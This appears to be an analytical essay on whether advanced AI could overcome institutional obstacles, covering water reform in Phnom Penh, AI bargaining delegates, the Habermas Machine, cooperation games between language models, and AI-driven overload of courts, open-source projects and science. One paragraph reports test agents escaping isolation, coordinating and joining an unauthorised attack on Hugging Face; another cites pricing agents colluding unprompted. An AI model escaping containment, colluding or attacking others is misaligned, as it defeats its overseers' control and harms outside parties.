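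Ek Sonn Chan, the engineer who led the reform, took over as manager in 1993. Much of his work depended on knowledge and organisation. His staff surveyed the customers, installed meters, formed teams to hunt for leaks and rewarded good work. A superintelligence could have helped with nearly all of this, and could probably have found the leaks and the false entries in the accounts sooner.

Other parts of the reform needed power. Ek removed or disciplined corrupt employees and disconnected influential people who would not pay. By his own account, a general held a gun to his head in a dispute over a water meter, and Ek came back with armed men and cut off his water. The government supported Ek, agreed to higher charges and in 1996 gave the authority autonomy. Foreign donors and lenders paid for much of the new equipment.

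This story involves several of the groups on Fukuyama's list, including households used to paying little, employees with something to lose and men with guns. Such obstacles can therefore be overcome, even in a poor country with weak courts, but the manager who overcame them needed both skill and the authority to act.

Fukuyama could reply that his machine has no such authority, and that Phnom Penh therefore supports him. This is fair if the machine works alone, but a machine that advised someone in Ek's position could overcome the obstacles by making that person more effective. A superintelligence could help a great deal if many other cities have a government willing to back reform but no manager able to carry it out, and very little if able managers are common but governments keep overruling them. We can't tell from one successful city which is more common, and Phnom Penh was unusual in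 having a new government and generous donors at the same time.

### Replies to the objection

Scott Alexander describes one common reply in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). A chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People may be just as unable to predict what a superintelligence would do about an obstacle that seems immovable. This is a reasonable warning against Fukuyama's "no way". It gives weaker support to the workaround reply, because humans use ladders and chainsaws against a chimpanzee without its consent. A superintelligence that treated a city council this way would have seized power rather than solved the council's problem.

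oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), makes a more detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. She accepts most of what they write about slow institutions, and thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But slow adoption, she argues, is a fact about institutions, and it can't show that the thing they are adopting resembles electricity. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on the world with their own minds. AI can do some of the thinking itself, so a general rule drawn from electricity and computers may not apply to it.

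She also challenges their view that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. The chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to a computer in 1997 and spent years arguing that a human and a computer together would beat the strongest computer alone. By her account, the human stopped adding anything around 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because speed matters so much, and they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. She counters with protein structure prediction, where humans had reached a plateau for reasons unrelated to speed.

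oliviahelens concedes that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people, and that an AI system with money could hire both people and other AI systems. She thus gives a mechanism, which the plain workaround reply lacks. The system could hire engineers and lawyers for a city, and perhaps guards to protect the pipes, but it could not get a council's vote this way without bribery.

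In a May 2026 post about the risks of AI, Kapoor and Narayanan note that their own argument from slow diffusion also has an exception, because an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Someone who wants to poison a city's water or disable its pumps doesn't need a permit or a majority. The need for consent therefore slows people who want to build something much more than people who want to wreck it, and institutions could hold back the benefits of AI for decades without preventing harms that come quite soon.

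In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that build better ones still. Elsewhere in the guide, they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about the thesis as a whole.

The footnote's concession makes better sense as a comment on how far to trust the guide's predictions than as a claim about the thesis itself. The guide maintains that the external limits would hold even if AI improved itself, so self-improvement should make no difference to whether the thesis is true. But the guide also predicts that bottlenecks outside the laboratory and unsolved research problems will keep self-improvement from producing a superintelligence. If AI came to improve itself anyway, the guide would have been wrong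 about some of those barriers, and there would be less reason to trust its view of the rest.

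## The case that AI makes agreement cheaper, and the trials of it

In the version of the river example where three lower towns pay the town at the spring to clean up, the four towns gain $2 million between them. But someone must measure the sewage, draft a contract and send inspectors for years afterwards. If that costs $3 million, the towns do better to leave the river dirty, even though nobody is being stubborn or has misunderstood anything. If AI did the same work for $100,000, the towns would have $1.9 million left to share.

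Transaction costs are the costs of finding, making and enforcing a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were low enough, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute without a regulator. The more modest hope is that AI will reduce them. That would not remove the conflict of interest, because the upper town would still refuse to clean up unless the others paid it. Nobody knows how often projects are stopped by transaction costs rather than by somebody who doesn't want to agree.

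### A delegate for every household

Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, proposes an ambitious version of the idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). Everyone would have an AI delegate that bargains with other people's delegates according to its user's wishes. If a delivery firm planned a route past the home of a child with asthma, the family's delegate would quote a fee for driving a diesel truck down the street, and the firm's delegate would compare the fee with the cost of a detour. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, the delegates would let her through free.

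Fukuyama's city could use something like this with the business owners who don't want crews digging up their streets. Each shop's delegate would say how much a two-day closure would cost the shop, and the utility would either pay or dig somewhere else. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, has taken up the general idea. A programme thesis for the agency (Obadia, 2026) describes AI agents that negotiate for people and verify what the other side does.

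A delegate must first learn what its owner wants. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), which considers agents that trade in digital markets rather than superintelligence, predicts that delegates will do better where preferences are simple. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the style of the house and its resale value. The buyer may be unable to put all this into words, and the agent may misread what the buyer does say. By the same reasoning, a delegate could represent a shopkeeper well on the price of a closed street but much less well on what kind of neighbourhood he wants.

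Searching for trades looks easier with AI agents, which can compare thousands of offers where a person would tire after a few. But in *Magentic Marketplace*, a 2025 simulation in which AI agents bought for customers and sold for businesses, Microsoft researchers found that the buyers tended to accept the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer.

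Easier search can also burden other people. When AI lets applicants send a tailored letter to every employer, employers have far more letters to read and find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to respond by charging for things that used to be free, such as posting a message. One reader of Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful, because the trouble people take shows how much they want something.

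Conflicts of interest return when the delegates discuss terms. If a project needs the consent of a hundred owners, each of them can hold out for an excessive payment. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which every owner privately tells the software the least they would accept. The software turns these figures into a single offer that pays every owner the same price. He argues that owners then do best by reporting honestly, because an owner who exaggerates may prevent the deal and gains nothing if it goes through.

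That isn't always true. Suppose a utility would pay up to $250,000 in total to close a street, and needs the consent of all three shopkeepers there, who would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000. They are all paid the same price, so it must be at least $60,000 each, or $180,000 in total. If the third shopkeeper claims he needs $80,000, the total rises to $240,000, the deal still goes through, and he gains $20,000 by lying. Krier's argument works better in a large group where no one owner's consent is essential, because each owner's figure then hardly affects the price.

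He also proposes a tax on the price each owner names. At a rate of 1% a year, for example, an owner who named $10 million would pay $100,000. Anyone who blocked a project would have to compensate the people who lost out as a result. These measures might well deter holdouts, but somebody would need the power to levy the tax and order the compensation. Owners who profit from their vetoes would presumably oppose giving anyone that power.

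AI might help most by checking that people keep their promises. A household that refuses to pay more for water because it expects the money to disappear might change its mind if its AI delegate could trace every payment. Krier wants automated audits of public spending partly for this reason. He concedes that a government can still break its word, because no higher authority can enforce the contract, and that private deals need courts to enforce them.

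Krier also concedes that someone must decide who holds which rights before the bargaining starts. If a factory has the right to pollute, its neighbours must buy clean air from it, and if they have a right to clean air, the factory must pay them to pollute. A poor farmer may sell his right cheaply because he needs cash now. Krier leaves the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have delegates cast equal votes instead of bidding. Politicians would still make the large decisions under his proposal, though they would be spared many small ones.

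### Advisers that rivals can trust

The researcher Carl Shulman has similar hopes for governments. In a July 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described points in the COVID-19 pandemic where honest AI advisers might have changed what officials did.

He suggested that local officials in Wuhan may have kept bad news from their superiors to protect their careers. An official who follows the advice of a system everyone trusts has an excuse if things go wrong, so reporting the outbreak becomes the safe choice. Politicians who hesitated to pay for untested vaccines would have had the same protection, and would also have looked worse if they had ignored a public forecast that came true.

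This partly answers the magic objection that intelligence does not by itself change anyone's interests. The official still cares about her career, but a trusted forecast changes which action is best for it. The mechanism wouldn't work on the contractor who earns his living from emergency repairs, because he doesn't need an excuse to oppose the new pipes.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked about an opposition party that gains when the government fails. Shulman replied that sabotage helps such a party only while voters blame the wrong people for the result. If even 5% of voters took seriously an honest AI's account of who was to blame, he said, they could act as swing voters and have an enormous political effect. That is plausible in a close election, but it doesn't help in a country without free elections.

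His proposal depends on people trusting the AI. If ChatGPT recommended regulations that happened to suit OpenAI, which makes it, people would reasonably wonder why. Shulman suggests that computer scientists on the left and on the right each train a system to predict events accurately, then examine its inner workings to find out what it represents as true. If the results match, people who can't check the details still have a reason to believe them, much as they can believe in the age of the dinosaurs because scientists of every religion accept it.

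Agreement between AI systems may be weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. Törnberg (2026) warns in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agents that seem independent may share the same underlying model, training data and errors. Rival parties would therefore need systems with different underlying models and training data, which is hard to arrange if developers all train on the same internet data. Even then, two parties could accept the same forecast of a water charge's effects and still disagree about who should pay it.

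### Knowing what other people know

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence is already here. In a November 2025 talk, covered in the Harvard Gazette article *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he applied the word to corporations, democracies and religions, because they can do things no individual can. This is an unusual use of the term. Bostrom reserves "collective superintelligence" for hypothetical systems much more powerful than current human groups, according to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety.

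In explaining why groups fail, Weyl emphasises common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. He argued in a December 2025 lecture, summarised by the Columbia Data Science Institute, that groups without such knowledge may be unable to coordinate even when their members privately agree. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", for example, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they can act on it only after a child laughs in public.

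He recommends software that shows people where they agree. Polis, an example he cites from Taiwan, groups people by their opinions and highlights statements that several groups support. Community Notes, which adds corrections to social media posts, publishes a note only when people with different views have rated it helpful.

Such tools should help when people would act if they knew that enough others would too. An airline that hesitated to fit satellite transmitters because most aircraft lacked them was roughly in this position. Common knowledge does not help the four towns with their original costs, because each town does better by not paying, no matter how sure it is that the others will pay.

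### The Habermas Machine

Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published the best-known trial of AI mediation in *Science* in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public debate. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in a series of experiments, usually in small groups that discussed a political question.

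Each member wrote an opinion in private. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the whole group's view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and choose a winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

Members preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight percentage points on average. This did not happen when people read one another's opinions without a mediator. Dissenters' criticisms carried considerable weight in the revised statements, so the system did not just repeat the majority view.

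A 56% preference is only slightly better than chance, but a machine that just matches a human mediator could serve thousands of groups at once. The human mediators in the main comparison were ordinary participants, not professionals, and the machine could not check whether what people wrote was true.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and several of the others asked whether such a system could let many people take part in a serious discussion as equals, which is hard to arrange with human mediators alone. They thought it might, but said it would take further empirical, technical and theoretical work.

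### Games played by language models

If AI delegates bargain for people, it matters how they behave towards one another. Researchers have tested this in simple games, where better reasoning has not reliably made the AI players more cooperative.

Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had language models play a public-goods game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). Each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all the players. With four players, anyone who gives 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so keeping them always leaves that player with more, but all four would double their points if they all gave. The four towns face the same problem. GPT-4o, which answers directly, gave its points 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, gave them 20%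 of the time.

In a one-round game without punishment, o1's choice is what textbooks predict for a selfish player. But in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found something similar in games where models played repeatedly and could join a group that allowed them to punish free-riders. Some ordinary language models kept cooperating at high levels, while the o1 models struggled to do so.

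An earlier experiment by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), points partly the other way. Language models shared a resource, such as a fishery, that recovered each month if they didn't take too much, and they could talk between rounds. Only the most capable models ever sustained the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. The models did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

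Perhaps stronger models are better at finding the strategy that the rules reward, which is restraint in a fishery they will need next month and selfishness in a single round. The results with punishment don't fit this explanation very well, and all three experiments used models that are now old. Still, the experiments make it unsafe to assume that delegates will cooperate better simply because they are more capable.

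Bargaining offers more room for agreement, because both sides can gain from a deal. In a competition that Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025, people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm negotiators generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a large share of the gains. The instructions people give their AI negotiators therefore affect both the total gains and how they are divided.

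Cooperation between delegates can also harm outsiders. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI agents that set prices for competing firms arrived at prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Similarly, the delegates of four towns might quickly agree to pipe all their sewage to a fifth.

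### Skill at tasks and skill at coordination

A system might excel at individual tasks but be poor at working with others. In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build an economic model around this difference. They call skill at tasks "competence" and define coordination as whatever lets agents work well together as a firm grows.

In their simplest example, a firm of *m* workers produces, per worker,

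*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1),

where *L* is competence and *c* is the workers' average coordination score. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. If *c* is below 1, the last term shrinks as *m* rises, because people spend more of their time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest when *m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1.

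| Coordination score | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No upper limit |

The formula for the best firm size does not include *L*, so workers who are twice as competent produce twice as much, but the best firm is no larger. Once the coordination score is close to 1, a small rise in it changes the best size enormously. Imas and colleagues emphasise that the formula is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured *c* for a real AI system.

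Imas and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems coordinate badly, and offer it as a reason why AI has so far changed the economy less than its test scores might suggest. In one set of tests, teams of language models failed at between 41% and 87% of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or failed to check results. In another, adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse.

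In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing in supposed isolation found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Törnberg notes that they divided tasks and did things that isolated agents probably could not have. The agents evidently could coordinate, but they pursued aims that nobody had given them.

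Coordination inside one organisation is also different from agreement between several. Copies of one model can share a goal, as members of a well-run department can, and this might let a water utility repair its pipes much faster. But a ministry and a council that both claim the right to set the water charge have different goals, and giving each a better-run staff would not settle their dispute.

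To show how separate AI systems can interact badly, Trivedi and colleagues imagine three competing services that book restaurant tables. Each makes phantom bookings to guarantee its own users a table. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in restaurants that are officially full. This happens even though every system does what its owner wants. The example is a problem for Krier, whose delegates are supposed to settle such conflicts by putting a price on the harm. Restaurants could charge a deposit for each booking, but the first to do so might lose customers to the others.

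Their explanation is that developers train AI against fixed data and fixed tests, whereas people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour once a new system is in use. Trivedi and colleagues argue that predicting these changes might not be enough, even for a superintelligence, because a forecast can itself alter what people do, and people may reject a decision they had no part in, however accurate the prediction behind it.

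The first part of this answer is weaker than it looks, since some forecasts come true partly because people believe them. A credible prediction that every airline will soon have satellite transmitters gives the remaining airlines a reason to buy them. The point about participation is stronger, and Krier could accept it, since his delegates are meant to let people take part in far more decisions. The whole argument is also about systems that developers train in isolation. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI among partners that adapt to it, so they do not claim that a cooperative superintelligence is impossible.

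### High stakes and people who profit from delay

The people who used the Habermas Machine weren't bound by the result, so they could endorse a statement about taxes without paying any more tax. In a real dispute over water charges, people would be agreeing to larger bills, and some who liked the wording might still refuse to sign. Language models in a public-goods game have even less at stake, because they can't spend their points or lose their jobs.

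The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a discussion, while the repair contractor has no reason to join one unless he wants to slow it down. Researchers could approximate his situation by paying one member of each group a bonus for every round that ends without agreement, without telling the others who it is. They would learn whether a mediator can identify the obstructive member and whether the group can go ahead without that person. The experiment would still differ from a city where the contractor's consent was legally necessary.

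AI delegates might make his position stronger. Negotiating takes up people's time, so they usually feel some pressure to compromise. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent uses only computing power, so it can start earlier, negotiate with many parties at once and hold out longer. This helps a family looking for a holiday rental, but the contractor's agent could also raise another objection to the new water main every day for years.

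## The case that AI slows or degrades social processes, and the record so far

Pessimists fear that capable AI will make many institutions slower or less reliable, even if everyone who uses it finds it helpful. Courts, scientific journals, employers and ministries are vulnerable because in each of them a few people examine what many others send in. The same is true of a water utility. If the law entitles a contractor to a reasoned answer to each objection, an AI agent that writes an objection in a minute can take up an engineer's whole day.

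### Cheap writing and scarce readers

Suppose a journal receives 90 papers a week and its reviewers can handle 100. Then AI makes papers easier to write, and 150 arrive every week. The reviewers fall behind by 50 a week, and after a year 2,600 papers are waiting. A paper submitted then will wait 26 weeks for review, even though the reviewers work as fast as before.

The reviewers could keep up by spending a third less time on each paper, but they would miss more mistakes. The journal could charge for submissions, but that would keep out authors who can't afford the fee as well as careless ones. Some authors would give up when they saw the queue, so it wouldn't grow forever, but they might not be the ones with the worst papers.

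One of the clearest cases comes from curl, a free program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. A small team maintains it and used to pay people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning plausible-looking rubbish from a chatbot, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real flaw. The share of real flaws had been above 15% in earlier years, so the team went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading about 20. Each report occupied several people, sometimes for hours. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, so honest researchers lost their reward too.

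Public consultations were receiving fake comments in bulk before modern chatbots existed. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for views on internet regulation in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them. Simple software was enough for that, but many of the fakes repeated the same few texts, whereas AI can word each one differently.

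The *Los Angeles Times* reported a newer case in early 2026. Southern California's air quality regulator had received more than 20,000 comments against proposed rules on gas heaters, sent through a campaign service that used AI. Its board then rejected the rules in June 2025. When staff contacted some of the supposed senders, a few denied writing anything. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were genuine, or whether the comments changed any votes.

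Scientific publishers face a similar burden. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, describes how rigorous human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck, making publishing slower and more expensive.

### When everyone's letter is good

AI can also do harm when the number of applications stays the same. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 30 can do it well. Of those 30, 80% write a strong letter, and so do 20% of the other 70.

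| Applicants | Strong letter | Weak letter |
|---|---|---|
| 30 able | 24 | 6 |
| 70 less able | 14 | 56 |

Of the 38 applicants with strong letters, 24 are able, so an applicant with a strong letter has a 63% chance of being able, compared with about 10% for one with a weak letter. Once AI writes a strong letter for everyone, that chance falls to 30%, the same as for any applicant, so the employer learns nothing from the letter. To find six able people, the employer has to interview about 20 applicants instead of ten.

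The six able applicants with weak letters gain from this. The old signal was useful, but it unfairly made them look like poor candidates, perhaps because they were writing in a foreign language. Now they have the same chance as anyone else.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, 2025) examines how language models affected hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became common, employers there preferred applications tailored to the job, and tailoring predicted good work. Afterwards, employers put much less weight on it. Using a model of the market, the paper estimates that if written applications carried no information, employers would hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. In practice, employers can partly make up the loss by using other information, such as reviews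 of past jobs.

However, Emma van Inwegen and colleagues found in an earlier experiment, reported in 2023, that software help with résumés made jobseekers on an online platform 8% more likely to find work. Employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. The software mainly corrected errors in what people had written. Clearer writing may have helped employers judge applicants' ability, whereas a chatbot that writes the whole letter can hide it.

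Science has the same kind of signal, because careful prose has tended to go with careful research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether this still holds. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts that a language model had probably helped write, and applied it to papers on three large websites where researchers post work before peer review. They measured the writing's complexity from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether a journal or conference had published each paper by June 2024.

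Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published by June 2024 if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. This is a crude measure of quality, since many good papers take longer to appear. But Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and those scores don't depend on how long a paper takes to be published.

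Here, elaborate prose from an AI-assisted author became a bad sign, whereas the strong letter in the job example merely became uninformative. This is possibly because authors with weak results rely on AI most heavily, though the data can't confirm it. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by the writing may go by an author's reputation or university instead. Outsiders whom AI had just helped to write good English would lose the most.

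### When both sides have better lawyers

Suppose the repair contractor sues the city for cancelling his contract. AI lets his lawyer write ten motions for the price of one. The city's lawyers use AI to answer all ten and file ten of their own. The contractor's chance of winning is roughly what it was before, but the judge now has 20 motions to read.

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) uses this kind of escalation to explain why cheaper legal work need not make justice cheaper. It distinguishes what lawyers produce, such as briefs and contracts, from what clients want, such as the end of a dispute. In a lawsuit, a lawyer's skill matters mainly relative to her opponent's. A client may also benefit from making the case expensive for the other side, because the side that faces higher costs usually settles on worse terms.

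Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Lawyers were abusing it long before AI. One team printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them almost unbearable to read. Searchable digital files should have made discovery cheaper, but they also let each side demand far more documents and overwhelm its opponent with far more. Among the 200 largest American companies, average spending on big lawsuits rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. An association of defence lawyers estimated that the parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial.

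Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too thin to prove that digital files caused the rise. The figures came from large companies and their lawyers, who have reason to stress how much discovery costs them. Still, total costs did not fall when document searches became cheaper.

Contracts have grown too. The typical merger agreement went from 35 pages in 1996 to 88 in 2016. The law professor John Coates, whom Curl and colleagues cite, thinks the extra pages mostly deal with real new risks. So some of what looks like an arms race may be better work, and the same could be true of the additional motions that AI makes possible.

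The comparison is different for the many people who have no lawyer. More than 70% of Americans sued over a consumer debt lose because they never respond, although many of the claims have no merit. New York offers a form with boxes to tick, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a doctrine about claims brought too late. A chatbot could quickly explain the term. The obstacle may be legal, because states forbid practising law without a licence and it isn't clear whether that covers chatbots. A federal judge protected a non-profit group that trained volunteers to help with the form, but an appeals court overturned the ruling.

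More people seem to be going to court without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), Anand Shah and Joshua Levy found that the share of US federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer, excluding cases brought by prisoners, had stayed near 11% for years and reached almost 17% in the 2025 fiscal year. The timing suggests that AI played a part, though other things changed in those years too. Some of the new cases will waste judges' time, but others will come from people with good claims who could not afford to bring them before.

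Some of the waste is easy to identify. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects court decisions worldwide about AI fabrications, such as citations of nonexistent cases. By the end of 2025 he had more than 500. That is few compared with the millions of cases that courts hear, but in each one a judge or an opposing lawyer had to search for something that didn't exist.

The larger increase in litigation is still a forecast. In a rough estimate that Curl and colleagues report, the law professor Yonathan Arbel expects AI to increase litigation by a factor of two to five. He calculates that the federal courts would need about twice their present capacity, and that giving them all the money the government now spends on civil legal aid would increase their capacity by at most 30%.

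Courts have some power to stop an arms race between litigants. A judge can limit the length of briefs or appoint one neutral expert in place of two hired ones. Each side might welcome such a limit because it also binds the opponent, just as the river board's fine binds all four towns. Judges already have the authority to impose many of these limits, so this harm seems easier to contain than the flood of new cases.

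### More papers without more progress

In their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the pessimistic argument to a whole institution, science. They begin with what they call the production-progress paradox. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but progress, by available measures, has been constant or even slowed.

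Scientific progress is hard to measure, so the evidence comes from several imperfect indicators. One study found that the number of "disruptive" papers, meaning those that later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them, has stayed roughly constant while their share of all papers has shrunk. In a survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people and money went into science in the later decades. In 1970, 90% of the papers behind that year's Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. Economists have also found that each researcher contributes less and less to improvements in computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

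Each indicator has weaknesses, some of which Narayanan and Kapoor point out. For example, the disruption measure does not flag AlphaFold, which earned its makers a Nobel prize, as disruptive. Still, the indicators all point to less progress per paper and per researcher than in the past, but they leave it less clear whether progress as a whole has slowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the flood of papers helped cause this. Scientists can read only so much, so when thousands of papers appear, they fall back on the famous ones and overlook unfamiliar ideas. Universities also reward scientists for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects over risky ones. If this is right, using AI to write more papers is, in their comparison, like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

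Another explanation is that scientists have already made the easier discoveries, so each new one takes more work. On this view, AI that did the extra work cheaply would help. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can explain only part of the slowdown, because new fields such as genetics and computer science keep opening up, with easy discoveries of their own. The evidence they collect fits both explanations fairly well, so it doesn't settle what effect AI would have.

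They also worry for reasons that don't depend on the number of papers. They report that, even before chatbots, misuse of machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found none clinically useful. They also fear that AI will make good predictions from bad theories, as astronomers did when they put the Earth at the centre of the universe and added small circles to the planets' orbits until the predictions fitted. Researchers who can already predict well may see no need for a better theory.

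Their final worry, about understanding, is that AI might drive researchers out of a field by solving its famous problems. The mathematician William Thurston had this effect on foliations, a topic in geometry. He proved so many results that others abandoned the topic, although plenty of good questions remained. His proofs were hard for newcomers to follow, and he had already proved the most prestigious results.

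When someone posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that it opened with AI leaders' predictions of cured cancers and a century of progress in a decade, but then discussed systems much like the language models of July 2025. The leaders were predicting what very different future systems would do. The commenter thought the essay's actual topic was worthwhile, but that the essay didn't answer the leaders' predictions.

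This is a fair objection to the argument about errors, since better systems should make fewer. It also weakens the comparison with ancient astronomy, because a superintelligence might propose the simpler theory itself. But scientists' limited attention and their universities' habit of counting papers don't depend on the quality of the AI, and they would still determine which discoveries scientists notice and build on. Both would matter much less if AI systems did most of the research and read one another's results, which is roughly what the leaders have in mind.

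AI's measured effects on science so far are mixed. Kusumegi and colleagues reported that scientists who began writing with AI went on to post more papers than similar scientists who had not. The increase was 36.2% on the website used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9% in biology, and 59.8% in the social sciences and law.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, a critique that shares the original study's main title, show that the method can produce spurious increases of this kind. The original study couldn't observe when a scientist started using AI, so it used the month of the first paper that the detector flagged. Suppose the detector flags 30% of papers at random. A month in which a scientist posts one paper then has a 30% chance of being picked as the starting month, while a month with three papers has a 66%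 chance. The months before the starting month contain no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to have few papers. Later months have no such restriction, so the average rises even if the scientist's habits never change.

Renault and colleagues tested this by replacing the AI detector with rules that could not detect AI, such as looking for the word "theory" or "from". They also reran the analysis on a period before ChatGPT existed. The apparent jump in output appeared each time. They don't claim that AI has no effect on output, and they cite other evidence that total submissions rose sharply after chatbots spread. They didn't examine the finding about complex prose, so the evidence that such prose has lost its value as a signal is now stronger than the evidence for how much more each scientist writes.

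*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics science covered shrank by 4.63% as AI spread, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. AI-assisted research moved toward areas that already had plenty of data.

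*AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a commentary on the study, points out that these are correlations. Ambitious scientists with large laboratories may be quicker to adopt AI. The study also covers several generations of AI, most of them older than chatbots. By contrast, Kusumegi and colleagues found that after Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, people who came from Bing opened books 26.3% more often than people who came from Google, and the papers they opened were newer. So scientists who use AI may read more widely even if they work on a narrower range of topics.

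### Expertise, reasons and the person who says no

An institution could also suffer because its own staff use AI, even if nobody floods or games it. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, make this argument about courts, universities and the press in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026). They call AI a "death sentence" for such institutions, even when people use it as its makers intend.

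They think AI undermines expertise first. An employee who takes over a job learns from the person who did it before and adapts that knowledge to new conditions. If a machine does the work, nobody learns it, and eventually nobody can tell when the machine is wrong. A water utility that let AI plan all its repairs for 20 years might have no engineer left who could check a plan.

They also think AI removes the points at which someone can stop and object. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. An AI system, they argue, has nothing at stake and no motive to defy its superiors. Finally, they argue that people who deal mostly with machines lose the habit of working out differences with colleagues. In a survey they cite, about half of the workers who had received shoddy AI-written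 work from a colleague then thought that person less creative and less capable.

Their most persuasive argument is about courts. They imagine a judge who gives a defendant an unusually long sentence because an AI system has calculated that it best balances deterrence, punishment and rehabilitation, though she can't explain the calculation. Even if the sentence is right, the defendant has been given no reasoning to challenge, and nobody can tell whether the next defendant will be treated the same way.

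Much of the rest is a prediction presented as a certainty. Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, asked in a published response what Hartzog and Silbey were comparing AI with. Real courts are slow, real universities are often badly run, and someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI help and no help. Paul Horwitz discusses Perlman's response in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. He finds the question somewhat beside the point, but he thinks the loss of respect for institutional roles began well before AI, which has only made it worse.

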